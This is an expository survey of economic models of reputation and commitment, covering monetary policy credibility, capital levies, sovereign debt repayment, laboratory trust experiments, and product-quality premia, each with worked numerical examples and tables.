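In periods 8 to 10, a policymaker who delivers zero inflation repeatedly surprises people who expected 4.5 percent. Their forecasts are nevertheless correct on average, because in each of these periods inflation is 4.5 points below the forecast with probability 0.55 and 5.5 points above it with probability 0.45. Her record alone could make the public look irrational, because it includes only periods in which the forecast was too high.

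Barro compared this to the *peso problem* in the study of exchange rates. While a government keeps its exchange rate fixed, people who allow for a possible devaluation expect, on average, a lower value for the currency than it turns out to have. Their errors are all in the same direction until the devaluation, when one large error offsets them. Similarly, over a long history with many policymakers, Barro expected inflation to be slightly lower than people predicted in many periods and much higher in a few.

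His formula supports this description only if the discount rate is high. At 10 percent, surprises in the two directions are almost equal in size and frequency. At 50 percent, people expect 2.5 percent inflation. Inflation is then 2.5 points lower than expected three times out of four and 7.5 points higher one time out of four, which is much closer to the peso pattern.

### Why the committed policymaker costs more

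An economy with a committed policymaker pays for the public's doubts. Zero inflation harms employment when people expect 4.5 percent. Barro describes her as biting the bullet. These are the costs to society in the last three periods of the example:

| Policymaker | Period 8 | Period 9 | Period 10 | Present value in period 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist who cheats in period 8 | −5 | 50 | 50 | 82 |
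| Opportunist who cheats in period 9 | 45 | −5 | 50 | 82 |
| Opportunist who cheats in period 10 | 45 | 45 | −5 | 82 |
| Committed | 45 | 45 | 45 | 123 |

The first three totals are equal because an opportunist who randomises must be indifferent about when to cheat. The committed policymaker never gains from a surprise, so her total is higher by the discounted value of 50 in the last period. Society is therefore better off if the policymaker turns out to be unable to commit.

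Commitment still has value. Measured from the start of the term, the loss is 57 under a committed policymaker and 38 under an opportunist, compared with 357 for eleven periods of known discretion. If the share of committed people among potential policymakers rose from 16.6 to 30 percent, an opportunist would imitate them with certainty for one more period, and the losses would fall to 36 and 17. Most of the benefit comes from the possibility that the policymaker is committed, so it also arises when an opportunist is in office.

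Barro assumed that the committed policymaker always chooses zero inflation, which would be best if everyone believed her. Because people are unsure whether she is committed, a small positive rate might be better, since they would expect only part of it and the rest would come as a welcome surprise. Barro raised the question of which rate she should commit to but made little progress on it.

### Why expectations do not fall

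Barro found it puzzling that several periods of zero inflation do not lower expected inflation. He called the result discouraging for anyone who relies on reputation to bring expectations down. People become more confident that the policymaker is committed, but they also know that an opportunist is more likely to cheat as the end approaches, and the two effects cancel out.

Barro checked whether this depended on his simple cost function by adding a term, (c/2)(π − πᵉ)², for the harm that any surprise does by misleading people about prices. The discretionary rate then rises with expected inflation. While the opportunist randomises, expected inflation can swing around a constant level, by less each time, but has no tendency to fall. With c = 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, that level is about 4.1 percent instead of 4.5. Barro conjectured, but did not prove, that more complicated cost functions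 would give much the same result.

Barro's policymakers can either break a promise freely or not break it at all. Rogoff instead assumed a range of reluctance between these extremes, known only to the policymaker. A central bank whose money growth is fixed by law, for example, might challenge the law in court or get around it by changing banking regulations, and outsiders cannot tell how reluctant it would be to do so. In the equilibrium Rogoff describes, nobody randomises. The least reluctant policymakers cheat first, and more reluctant ones cheat later, if at all.

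Expected inflation then rises during a run of zero inflation, because the policymakers still holding out have higher costs and would go on waiting unless the prospects for next period became worse. But at a discount rate of 10 percent the rise is small. In the example above, expected inflation would go from about 4.5 percent towards 5. Barro's constant rate is therefore a special case, but a good approximation to the general case.

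Expectations can fall once in Barro's model if the term is short and few people trust the policymaker at the start. Suppose she serves three periods and only 5 percent of potential policymakers are committed. The formulas then give expected inflation of 8.3 percent in the first period. If she delivers zero inflation, expected inflation falls to 4.5 percent and stays there. This resembles the situation of a new central banker facing a sceptical public. With a long term and a better starting reputation, people expect no inflation at first and begin to worry only near the end. One would expect the reverse when a government sets out to end high inflation.

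Backus and Driffill noted that inflation in their model tends to be higher towards the end of a term, somewhat like a political business cycle. Rogoff replied that the evidence suggests policy is most distorted before elections in which the incumbent is running again, not in a final term. Output in the model is also no higher on average before elections, because booms under opportunists and recessions under committed policymakers cancel out.

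Barro's other reservation was that the theory relies on differences between individuals, whereas he would have preferred to explain inflation by institutions. But if all potential policymakers were the same, people would learn nothing from watching them, and the model would reduce to the earlier ones with their many equilibria. Rogoff added that the public's initial beliefs are a free parameter. These beliefs strongly affect the predictions, and the theory does not explain where they come from. Barro also suggested that T might measure how long a policymaker keeps her type rather than her term of office, but he did not model a change of type; Phelan later did.

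### A tough policymaker who wants to be recognised

Barro's committed policymaker makes no choices and delivers zero inflation whether or not it convinces anybody. Vickers (1986), in *Signalling in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information*, studied policymakers who differ in their preferences and can use policy to show them. Vickers used the British political slang of the time, calling a policymaker who cares more about inflation than unemployment "dry" and one with the opposite priorities "wet".

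In a two-period example with Barro and Gordon's cost function, a = 1 for both policymakers, but b is 10 for the wet one and 4 for the dry one. In the last period, the wet policymaker chooses 10 percent inflation and the dry one 4 percent. If people believe the policymaker is dry rather than wet, they expect 6 points less inflation in that period. This lower expectation is worth 60 to the wet policymaker and 24 to the dry one, or 54.5 and 21.8 when discounted to the first period at 10 percent.

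In the period before the last, either policymaker loses half the square of the difference between the inflation rate she chooses and the one she prefers. The wet policymaker would go from 10 percent to zero to pass for dry, because she would lose only 50. She would not go below −0.44 percent, where her loss reaches 54.5. The dry policymaker can therefore prove that she is dry by letting prices fall by slightly more than 0.44 percent. She loses about 9.9 by doing this but gains 21.8. The wet policymaker then has no reason to pretend and chooses 10 percent at once. In the last period, the dry policymaker returns to 4 percent.

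In this equilibrium, the public's doubt about the policymaker's type disappears after one period, so it no longer restrains Barro's opportunist. Barro's result therefore depends on the committed type being unable to do anything that an opportunist would be unwilling to copy. The dry policymaker has to deflate more when more periods remain, because the wet one then gains more from passing as dry. Rogoff mentions other signals that might serve the same purpose, such as running a smaller budget deficit or appointing conservative central bankers. Illing (1998), in *Gradualism vs Cold Turkey*, later asked whether the new European Central Bank had a reason to establish its reputation through restrictive policy from the start.

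Rogoff found that the uniqueness of the equilibrium also depends on how the model describes the tough type. In his version where policymakers lose different amounts by breaking their word, suppose people are certain of inflation and take a period of zero inflation to mean only that inflation will come next period. If the term is long enough, even a policymaker who loses by breaking her word may then inflate at once, because otherwise she would face high expected inflation every period without gaining any trust. Rogoff could rule out this outcome by assuming that some policymakers are "robots" who never inflate, but if every policymaker is free to choose, Barro's equilibrium may not be unique.

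### Noisy control and changing aims

In all of these models, people see exactly what the policymaker did. Cukierman and Meltzer dropped this assumption in *A Theory of Ambiguity, Credibility, and Inflation under Discretion and Asymmetric Information* (1986). Their policymaker controls the money supply imperfectly, and the importance she attaches to stimulating the economy drifts over time. She knows her current aims, but the public sees only money growth. When money grows unusually fast, people cannot tell whether her aims have changed or she has missed her intended money growth.

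Suppose money grows 4 points faster than people expected. If lasting changes in the policymaker's aims and accidental errors in controlling money growth are both normally distributed with the same variance, people should attribute 2 of the 4 points to a change in aims. If the errors have nine times the variance, people should attribute only 0.4 points to it. They then barely change their expectations of future money growth, so stimulating the economy does her little harm later. Cukierman and Meltzer found that less precise control leads her to choose higher and more variable money growth. They used this to explain why countries with high inflation also tend to have variable inflation.

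They define credibility as how quickly the public recognises a change in the policymaker's aims. Noisy control lowers it. Stable aims lower it too, because people who think the policymaker's aims rarely change attribute more of any surprise to error. In Barro's model reputation collapses after a single bad period, but in this one small surprises change expectations a little and large ones change them more. Rogoff had considered this kind of gradual response more plausible than the all-or-nothing reactions in Barro and Gordon's model.

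Cukierman and Meltzer also showed that a policymaker may prefer poor control even when she could have better. Rogoff illustrates why with a one-period example. Let a = 1, and let b be 0 or 2 with equal probability, so that she chooses inflation of either 0 or 2 percent. If people know b in advance, they expect the inflation she chooses, and her cost is 0 or 2, an average of 1. If they do not know b, they expect 1 percent. When b is 2, inflation is one point higher than they expected, which reduces her cost from 2 to 0. When b is 0, inflation is one point lower than they expected, but she does not mind because she does not then care about stimulating the economy. Her average cost falls to 0 because, although people's expectations are right on average, inflation exceeds them only when she values the stimulus.

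Cukierman and Meltzer offered this as an explanation for the Federal Reserve's preference for ambiguity, which Marvin Goodfriend had documented the same year. They assume that the policymaker pursues her own political aims, so ambiguity benefits her but not necessarily the public. It also has a drawback for her, since poor control makes inflation more variable. Rogoff suspected that a central bank would find ambiguity less attractive if people already expected low inflation from it, because noise makes that trust harder to maintain. He also noted that Cukierman and Meltzer had shown their equilibrium to be unique only among those in which expectations respond to past money growth in a fixed proportion, and had not ruled out others.

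## Taxing capital and repaying debt without commitment, 1980 to 1998

A capital levy is a one-off tax on wealth people have already accumulated. If nobody expects it, it raises money without discouraging saving, because the saving has already happened. Surprise inflation works as a capital levy on people who hold government debt, and a tax can do the same to owners of machines and buildings. Before people invest, a government does best to promise a low tax on capital. Once the capital exists, even a government that cares only about its citizens would rather tax it than their wages, because a tax on wages makes people work less.

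Stanley Fischer (1979) analysed this case in *Dynamic inconsistency, co-operation and the benevolent dissembling government*, a working paper that became an article in 1980. The government in the title is benevolent because it wants what its citizens want, and dissembling because it would serve them best by making a promise and breaking it.

### Breaking a promise for everyone's good

Chari and Kehoe (1990), in *Sustainable Plans*, used a variant of Fischer's economy. Suppose, for example, that each person starts with 6 units of a good. In the first period she eats or saves them, and each unit saved becomes 2 in the second period, when she also works and produces one unit an hour. The government then needs 12 units per person, which it raises by taxing wages and capital. The capital tax applies to both the amount she saved and the return on it.

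Suppose her welfare is the amount of the good she consumes minus h²/98, where h is the number of hours she works. She then works 49 hours if she keeps her whole wage, and proportionally fewer if she keeps only part of it.

She is willing to save as long as the capital tax is at most 50 percent, because each unit she saves then leaves her with at least one unit after tax. A government that can commit therefore promises a tax of exactly 50 percent. This tax raises 6 units per person, and a wage tax of one seventh raises the other 6.

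| | Saved | Tax on capital | Tax on wages | Hours worked | Consumption | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government keeps its promise | 6 | 50% | 14% | 42 | 42 | 24 |
| Government breaks it after people have saved | 6 | 100% | 0% | 49 | 49 | 24.5 |
| People expect the levy | 0 | 100% | 43% | 28 | 22 | 14 |

In the second row, the government takes all 12 units of capital and abolishes the wage tax. Each person pays 6 units more on her capital and 6 less on her wages. Because she now keeps everything she earns, she chooses to work seven more hours, and her welfare rises by 0.5. But if people foresee the levy, they save nothing, so the wage tax must raise all 12 units and welfare falls to 14.

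Tesfatsion (1986), in *Time inconsistency of benevolent government*, notes that the problem disappears from Fischer's model if the government uses only taxes that do not distort behaviour. In the example, it could charge everyone a fixed 12 units whatever they save or earn. People would then save all 6 units and work 49 hours, and welfare would be 24.5 from the start, which a surprise could not improve.

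### Which tax policies can last

Chari and Kehoe repeated this two-period economy infinitely many times. Everybody knows the government's aims, so only the threat of losing trust can restrain it. A policy is *sustainable* if, after every history of taxes, the government and every household each do the best they can, given what they expect of the others.

In one sustainable outcome, nobody invests. Each household expects a 100 percent tax on capital and saves nothing. The government then has no capital to protect and no reason to set a lower tax, so the expectation is correct. Households can also punish a government that betrays them by adopting the same expectation, although Rogoff's question of how people would coordinate on it remains open.

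Chari and Kehoe also proved that no sustainable outcome is worse than this one. If people save anything, the government can tax their savings without distorting anything, which leaves them better off than if it taxed only wages. Rogoff could always devise a harsher punishment in Barro and Gordon's model, but none exists here, so a tolerable tax policy can last only if the threat of losing all investment is enough to enforce it.

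Let U be welfare per round while the government keeps its promise, Uᵈ welfare in the round in which it breaks it, and Uˢ welfare without investment. With the discount factor δ, the government keeps its promise if

U/(1 − δ) ≥ Uᵈ + δUˢ/(1 − δ).

With the numbers above, this condition is 24/(1 − δ) ≥ 24.5 + 14δ/(1 − δ), which holds if δ is at least 1/21, or about 0.05. In Chari and Kehoe's own example, which has different tastes and larger public spending, the minimum δ is about 0.1. Very little patience is needed because breaking the promise gains 0.5 once and then loses 10 in every later round.

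These limits are low partly because of the assumption that capital lasts for only one round, which means a levy can take only what people have just saved. If it could also take factories built over several decades, the government could do without wage taxes for longer and would be more tempted to impose the levy.

Patient governments can also sustain worse policies. At a 50 percent tax people gain nothing by saving, so they might save only 3 of their 6 units. Welfare is then about 20.1 if the government keeps its promise and 21 if it doesn't. This outcome requires a discount factor of about 0.13, and outcomes with hardly any saving require about 0.43. Some governments are therefore patient enough for the best policy but not for a mediocre one. In Barro and Gordon's model the ideal policy was the hardest to enforce. The order is reversed here because low savings require a high wage tax, which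 makes seizing capital more tempting. Chari and Kehoe found the same pattern in their example, between discount factors of 0.1 and 0.48, but attributed it to the particular numbers they used.

A few policies cannot last however patient the government is. One such policy is to tax wages at 57 percent when there is no capital. This would raise the same 12 units as a 43 percent tax, because people would work only 21 hours. Welfare would be 10.5, and the government could always do better by cutting the tax.

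The results depend on people seeing only totals, not what their neighbours do. If they could watch one another, they could also punish one another. Everyone might then save everything and work the full 49 hours despite the taxes, for fear that a single shirker would end the arrangement. If people were patient enough, this could achieve what the government could otherwise achieve only with a fixed charge.

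### Borrowing abroad and saving abroad

A government that has borrowed abroad is tempted not to repay. Lenders at home usually hold collateral, but foreign lenders can seize very little from a state that defaults. Loans to poorer countries nevertheless grew rapidly between 1973 and 1982. Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz proposed in 1981 that countries repay because they want to be able to borrow again.

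Herschel Grossman and John Van Huyck refined this idea in *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*. In their model, lenders distinguish excusable defaults, which happen for reasons both sides had tacitly allowed for, from unjustified refusals to pay. A country sometimes defaults excusably and keeps its reputation, so its debt works partly as insurance. It never defaults without an excuse, because it would lose more from being unable to borrow than it would gain by not paying.

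In *Sovereign Debt* (1988, published in a journal in 1989), Bulow and Rogoff argued that a reputation for repaying cannot support any lending. They accepted that nobody would lend to a defaulter again, but pointed out that the defaulter could still save.

Suppose a country has good and bad harvests in alternate years, and the interest rate is 10 percent. It borrows 100 in each bad year and repays 110 in the next good one. In one good year it defaults and puts 100 of the 110 it owes into a foreign bank. In the next bad year it withdraws 110, and in the good year after that it deposits 100 again. It now has 10 more to spend every year than if it had kept borrowing and repaying. Lenders can work this out in advance, so they never make the first loan.

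Real harvests are less regular, so Bulow and Rogoff let the defaulting country buy insurance instead. The country pays a foreign investor in advance and receives more when things go badly. If it defaults when its debt is as large as it ever gets relative to the value of its future output, the money it would have paid its lenders from then on is enough to buy at least as much insurance as they were providing, with some left over. The proof assumes nothing about the country's tastes except that it prefers more to less, but it rules out debts that lenders expect the country to cover with new loans for ever.

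The argument implies that reputation can enforce a promise only if whoever breaks it cannot replace what the other side provided. The models of inflation and taxation meet this condition without stating it. A central bank that loses the public's trust cannot get low inflation expectations from anyone else, and a government that has seized capital cannot turn to other citizens for savings. A borrower, however, can replace what its lenders did for it. Bulow and Rogoff describe their result similarly, saying that reputation cannot support debt if the country gains nothing from dealing with any specific lender.

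They concluded that lending depends on direct sanctions, such as lawsuits in the lenders' countries, seizure of assets abroad and interference with trade. Suppose creditors could cost a defaulter 5 a year for as long as it refused to pay. At 10 percent interest, those losses have a present value of 55, counting the current year, so the country could never owe more than that. In practice it might owe less, since countries can bargain with their creditors.

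Historical studies by Barry Eichengreen and by Peter Lindert and Peter Morton gave Bulow and Rogoff some support. A poorer country's access to credit depended on the size of its economy and its trade, but did not seem to depend on whether it had repaid in the past. Countries in default also usually had to settle with their old creditors before they could borrow again, which Bulow and Rogoff attributed to the creditors' legal rights. They therefore argued that "debts which are forgiven will be forgotten" and saw no reason for a country to refuse debt relief to protect its reputation.

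Bulow and Rogoff's theorem is less secure when the country has information that lenders lack. A default might make investors suspect that the country had neglected investment at home, and they would then charge it more for insurance. Bulow and Rogoff conceded that their proof does not directly cover this case, but conjectured that the result would still hold. They also considered a country that cannot find foreign assets that pay out when its own economy does badly. They thought this gap in insurance was too small to support much debt, because commodity prices and many other risks move together across countries.

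### Default as evidence about the government

In 1995 Harold Cole, James Dow and William English gave a different explanation of why governments settle old debts. In their model, lenders cannot tell whether a government is relatively short-sighted or relatively far-sighted, and one kind can replace the other. A short-sighted government defaults, and a far-sighted successor can then show lenders that it is different by paying something on the old debt.

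Suppose settling a defaulted debt costs a government 40 and makes lenders willing to lend it 60 next year. A short-sighted government with a discount factor of 0.5 would default on the new loan too. The 60 is worth only 30 to it now, so it does not settle. A far-sighted government with a discount factor of 0.9 intends to repay. If access to credit is worth 10 a year to it from next year on, that access is worth 90 now, so it settles. Lenders can therefore trust a government that has settled.

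This would also explain the finding that countries with poor records could borrow, since a default that an earlier government made and has since been settled reveals little about the present one. But the model alone does not explain why a government would repay when it could save the money abroad instead. Bulow and Rogoff had argued that their theorem holds even if lenders do not know the country's preferences, so a far-sighted government that can save as profitably as it can borrow would still do better to keep the 40. For such a government to repay, something must make saving less attractive, such as the fear that a short-sighted successor would spend the money.

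Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe answered the objection more directly in 1998. In their model, a government that defaults on its foreign lenders can also lose the trust of the many other people it deals with. It can't replace all of those people, even if it can replace its lenders.

The capital levy shows how large this effect could be. Suppose households save because they think their government may be the type that always keeps its word. If it defaults on a foreign loan, they learn that it isn't that type, expect a levy and stop saving. In the earlier example, they then lose 10 units per person in every later round, which has a present value of 90 at a discount factor of 0.9. The government would therefore repay a foreign debt of nearly 90 per person, even if it could save abroad on perfect terms.

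Such a link between separate dealings would look arbitrary if people merely followed a trigger strategy, since nothing requires households to respond when the government defaults on foreign banks. Households have a reason to respond if they are unsure of the government's type, because the default is evidence about how it will treat them. That evidence is strong only if they believe honesty is a general trait, since a government might cheat foreigners and still keep its promises to its own voters.

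Bulow and Rogoff had foreseen a version of this reply. They agreed that if countries responded to a default by starting a trade war, the prospect could support some debt. But they counted the trade war as another sanction, so a country could owe at most what it would lose in the trade war. Both sides therefore agree that a country needs something to lose besides its access to credit, but they disagree about whether that loss is large and whether it should be called reputation.

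### Peasants and dictators in the laboratory

Governments rarely gain or lose the ability to commit while everything else stays the same, but an experimenter can arrange this by changing who moves first. Van Huyck, Battalio and Walters did this in *Commitment versus Discretion in the Peasant-Dictator Game* (1995), using a game that Walters had presented as a capital-levy problem in her undergraduate thesis, *Commitment, Discretion and Reputation in Noncooperative Games* (1991).

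A player called the peasant has a stock of beans and chooses how many to plant. The planted beans multiply, and a player called the dictator takes a share of the harvest. Under commitment the dictator announces the tax before the peasant plants, and cannot change it. Under discretion he sets it after the harvest. The experimenters paid the players in cash, and varied the stock and the rate of return so that a fully planted stock always produced a harvest worth one dollar. If the stock is worth 50 cents and doubles when planted, the theory gives these figures:

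| | Tax | Planted | Dictator earns | Peasant earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 50% | 50 cents | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| Discretion | 100% | Nothing | Nothing | 50 cents |
| Equal division of the gain | 25% | 50 cents | 25 cents | 75 cents |

Commitment made the players significantly more efficient, as predicted. Bracht and Feltovich (2007), in *Efficiency in the trust game*, report that both the peasant and the dictator earned much more on average when the dictator moved first. The theory predicts this for the dictator but not for the peasant, because a tax of 50 percent leaves her no better off than if she had planted nothing. Peasants can do better under commitment if dictators set taxes below the highest rate peasants would accept, or if peasants who trust a dictator under discretion lose their harvest. Van Huyck and his colleagues examined whether fairness and trust could explain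 the results that the theory did not predict.

In a follow-up published in 2001, they tested whether reputation could replace commitment. In the commitment and discretion treatments, players met new partners at random from round to round. In the reputation treatment, the same two players stayed together, and the dictator set the tax after the harvest. After each round there was a five-in-six chance of another, which served as the discount factor and meant that a pair could expect to play six rounds on average.

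In the example above, a dictator who always takes 50 cents can expect $3, whereas one who seizes the harvest gets $1 and then nothing. Even a dictator who takes only 25 cents can expect $1.50. Dictators therefore earn more by keeping their word, provided that peasants stop planting after a betrayal.

In the experiment, average earnings were higher with reputation than under discretion, but lower than under commitment. Reputation worked less well when the return on planting was lower, probably because a dictator could then be trusted only if he kept nearly all of the gain, which left peasants little reason to risk planting. For example, if a stock of 80 cents grows to a dollar, the highest tax a peasant will accept is 20 percent, which brings the dictator 1.20 dollars over six rounds. If they split the gain equally, he gets only 60 cents over those rounds, so he would rather seize the dollar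 at once.

Duffy and Heinemann (2020), who had people play a repeated version of Barro and Gordon's game, likewise found reputation a poor substitute for commitment.

Bracht and Feltovich tested a commitment that players could choose to make. An investor has 2 units, which become 8 if she hands them to another player. He can return half or keep everything. Before she decides, he may place a deposit that he forfeits if he keeps everything. With a deposit of more than 4, he is better off returning half. Players who could make a deposit that large nearly always did so, and investors generally trusted them, with good reason. When players could make only a smaller deposit or none, investment began at a similar level but fell over the rounds, in some cases to zero.

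## Sellers, repeat business and a small chance of honesty, 1981 to 1992

Few sellers leave a deposit with their customers, as players could in Bracht and Feltovich's experiment, but a seller who cheats may lose future sales. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when that loss is large enough to keep a firm honest if no court will enforce its promises.

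They assumed conditions that favour honesty. Buyers share information freely and never forget, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them in the next period. A firm that charges the ordinary competitive price will still cheat. Competition pushes that price down to the cost of production, so an honest firm earns nothing extra on future sales and loses nothing when its customers leave. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the quality they can check before buying.

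The firm will be honest only if the price exceeds its costs by enough to make future sales worth keeping. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money" that customers pay for good quality. They trace the idea to Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than equally skilled workers because customers trusted them with precious metals.

### How large the premium must be

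Carl Shapiro worked out the smallest sufficient premium in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), a working paper. Let c be the cost of a good product and c₀ the cost of the worst one the seller can legally supply. Let p be the price and r the interest rate per period. A seller who stays honest earns p − c in this and every later period, which is worth (p − c)(1 + r)/r today. One who cheats earns p − c₀ once and then leaves the market. Honesty is at least as profitable if

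p ≥ c + r(c − c₀).

Suppose a good product costs 10 to make, the worst costs 6 and the interest rate is 10 percent. The price must be at least 10.40 to keep the seller honest. At that price, a seller who cheats earns 4.40 once, which equals the present value of earning 0.40 honestly every period, starting now.

New sellers do not compete this premium away, because a newcomer has no record and buyers pay her only 6 for her first product, even if she spends 10 on making it. She loses 4 at first and then earns 0.40 in every later period, a return of 10 percent. A higher price would attract more sellers, so the smallest premium that keeps sellers honest is also the largest that competition allows. In the published version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), Shapiro likewise describes the premium as both a deterrent to cheating and a return on the seller's investment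 in her reputation.

The longer a seller can go on cheating, the higher the premium. If customers buy only once every five years, the interest rate between purchases is 61 percent and the premium is 2.44. If they buy every year but have only an even chance of noticing bad quality after each purchase, the premium is 0.80. A minimum quality standard that raises the cost of the worst permitted product from 6 to 8 halves the premium from 0.40 to 0.20, but buyers who preferred the cheaper version can no longer get it.

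In this version of Shapiro's model, each seller makes one product per period. Klein and Leffler's firms can produce more when they cheat, which makes cheating more attractive. They calculate that at an interest rate of 5 percent, some premium is still high enough to deter cheating if a cheating firm would not expand its output by more than 20 times. Paper money is their example of a product for which no premium is high enough, since printing more costs almost nothing. They see this as a reason governments usually supply it, a solution they call "far from costless". As the models of inflation show, a government faces a similar temptation.

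### Expensive signs and famous faces

Klein and Leffler also explained why competition does not eliminate the premium. A firm cannot win customers by charging less, because buyers would take a lower price as a sign that it intends to cheat. Instead, firms spend money on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as a logo, an elaborate sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. This spending uses up the profit from the premium, and the firm loses what it has spent if it cheats. A franchise chain can put a franchisee in a similar position by owning the land he builds on, because he loses his investment if the chain dismisses him.

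On this view, an advertisement can inform buyers even if it doesn't describe the product. If they see that a firm has paid a celebrity a large fee, they can infer that the firm expects to earn a premium for a long time. The celebrity doesn't have to use the product, and the firm has reason to publicise the fee.

Klein and Leffler cite aspirin sales as evidence. Unbranded products had 7 percent of the market for ordinary aspirin but only 1 percent of the market for children's aspirin, where Klein and Leffler expected buyers to care more about quality. The figures fit the theory, but they would look the same if parents believed, rightly or wrongly, that famous brands were better.

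The premium can work if buyers know only that the firm will close some day, but not if they know when. If they know the date, trust unravels backward from the last period, as in the chain-store example.

Rasmusen (1989), in *A Simple Model of Product Quality with Elastic Demand*, interprets Klein and Leffler's result as one equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game. The result therefore shares a weakness of the trigger strategy in the first section, because buyers might just as well expect the worst quality forever and pay only 6.

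### The product-choice game

Mailath and Samuelson use a simpler game without prices to show how doubt about the seller's type can rule out such a lack of trust. In each period a new buyer orders either a customised or a standard product, and the seller chooses high or low effort without knowing which the buyer ordered. In each pair below, the seller's payoff comes first.

| | Customised | Standard |
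|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low effort always gives the seller 1 more than high effort. If the buyer expects high effort with probability p, the customised product gives him 3p and the standard one 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. He therefore orders the customised product if p is above one half. If they play only once, the seller chooses low effort, the buyer orders the standard product, and both get 1. If the seller could commit to high effort, she would get 2.

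If the game repeats forever and later buyers see her past effort, a seller whom everybody knows to be opportunistic gets an average payoff between 1 and 2. It cannot be below 1, because low effort gives her at least that much whatever the buyer orders. It cannot exceed 2, because in any period when she might choose high effort, that choice must be at least as good for her as low effort, and it brings her at most 2 in that period. In any period when she is certain to choose low effort, the buyer foresees it and she gets 1.

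A patient enough seller can get any average payoff between 1 and 2. If one instance of low effort would end buyers' trust for good, as in the first section, she can get 2 in every period if her discount factor is at least 0.5. If buyers expect high effort only in alternate periods, and the threat is the same, she gets an average of about 1.5 and needs a discount factor of at least about 0.71. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, attributes the general result to 1988 work by Drew Fudenberg, David Kreps and Eric Maskin. Knowing that a seller is more patient does not help predict which average she will get.

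### At most six doubting buyers

In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989), Fudenberg and Levine showed that a small doubt about the seller's type rules out the low payoffs if she is patient enough. Suppose buyers think there is a 1 percent chance that she is a commitment type who always works hard. The remaining 99 percent can include opportunists and sellers with any other fixed habits.

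If the seller works hard in every period, her reputation never falls. Let μ be her reputation at the start of a period and p the probability that the buyer assigns to high effort, taking all types into account. The committed type is certain to work hard, so by Bayes' rule the seller's reputation after high effort is μ/p, which is at least μ because p is at most 1.

A buyer orders the standard product only if p is one half or less. If the seller then works hard, the seller's reputation at least doubles. A reputation that starts at 1 percent can double only six times, to 64 percent, because a seventh doubling would take it above 100. So at most six buyers can order the standard product from a seller who always works hard, however long the game lasts.

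The worst case for her is that these six buyers come first. She would then get 0 for six periods and 2 in every period afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.99, her average payoff would be 2 × 0.99⁶, or about 1.88. An opportunist could choose to work hard in every period, so no equilibrium can give her less than this.

In general, if the initial reputation is μ₀, the number of doubting buyers cannot exceed log μ₀/log(1/2). The seller's guaranteed payoff depends on this number and on her discount factor:

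| Initial reputation | Most doubting buyers | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 1.06 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 0.77 | 1.83 | 1.98 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19 | 0.27 | 1.65 | 1.96 |

A guaranteed payoff below 1 doesn't help the seller, because she can get 1 from low effort alone. For any given discount factor, the guarantee disappears as her initial reputation approaches zero. But the number of doubting buyers grows slowly as that reputation falls, so even a one-in-a-million chance that she is honest is worth a great deal to a very patient seller.

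Kreps and Wilson, and later Barro, had solved their models period by period, and the solutions depended on which types they allowed. Fudenberg and Levine could derive their bound without knowing how the players behave in equilibrium. It holds in every Nash equilibrium, and adding other types does not weaken it as long as the hard-working type keeps the same initial probability. For a patient player in games of this kind, the bound resolves two of Rogoff's objections to the monetary models, that they allowed too many outcomes and that they depended heavily on people's initial beliefs.

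The theorem does not imply that the seller always works hard. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* that a long good record need not convince buyers that she is committed. Buyers only have to expect high effort in the next period. The theorem requires a type who works hard whatever the temptation. Later authors dropped this assumption by making every type tempted.

### Unreliable reports and deliberate lotteries

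*Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1992) extended the result to buyers who see only a noisy signal of effort. In Mailath and Samuelson's example, buyers see a good report with probability 2/3 after high effort and 1/3 after low effort. A buyer who thinks high and low effort equally likely expects a good report half the time, so a good report multiplies the seller's reputation by 4/3 and a bad one by 2/3.

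If the seller always works hard, good reports are twice as common as bad ones. Her reputation then grows by about 6 percent per period in the long run while buyers doubt her, instead of doubling each time. A more recent proof by Olivier Gossner implies that, from a reputation of 1 percent, the expected number of doubting buyers is at most 81. This guarantees her a payoff of about 1.84 with a discount factor of 0.999, but with a discount factor of 0.99 it guarantees less than the payoff of 1 she can get from low effort.

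Noise weakens the guarantee but can make reputation more valuable. If everyone knew that the seller was opportunistic and reports were this unreliable, in the only equilibrium she would exert low effort in every period and get a payoff of 1, at least if buyers could see one another's orders. The guarantee applies to her average payoff from the start of the game, and later work showed that under noise her reputation eventually fades.

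The 1992 result also covers sellers who commit to choosing their effort at random with fixed odds, because a single delivery is only a noisy signal of those odds. Suppose buyers see effort perfectly and believe there is a 1 percent chance that the seller is committed to working hard two thirds of the time. An opportunist with a discount factor of 0.999 can then secure a payoff of about 2.17 by imitating that kind of seller, compared with at most 2 if buyers knew she was an opportunist. If buyers also allow for sellers who work hard only slightly more than half the time, a patient enough opportunist can secure almost 2.5, the Stackelberg payoff. Fudenberg and Levine showed that in most games of this kind she cannot get more than the Stackelberg payoff.

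### Buyers who return and buyers who stay away

The proof relies on each buyer caring only about his own purchase. Suppose instead that one buyer returns every period and has always ordered the standard product. From the seller's good record he can learn how hard she works on standard orders, but not how she would respond to a customised one. He may suspect that after one customised order she would choose low effort for ever. He would then gain 1 now by ordering it and lose 1 in every later period, so he would not try it if his discount factor were above one half. Wolitzky uses this kind of suspicion to explain why the theorem fails with long-lived buyers, even if the seller is much more patient than they are. Noisy signals can restore the theorem, because they also help buyers learn how the seller responds to different events.

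A seller may also go out of business before she can prove herself. A shop with an even chance of closing after each doubting buyer would survive six of them one time in 64. Luo (2024), in *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, shows that when the players' actions can end the game for good, reputation may be worthless even to a patient player whose actions everybody sees. She can still get her Stackelberg payoff if the game is likely enough to continue that she has reason to resist temptation, and if people with the same beliefs about her always act the same way.

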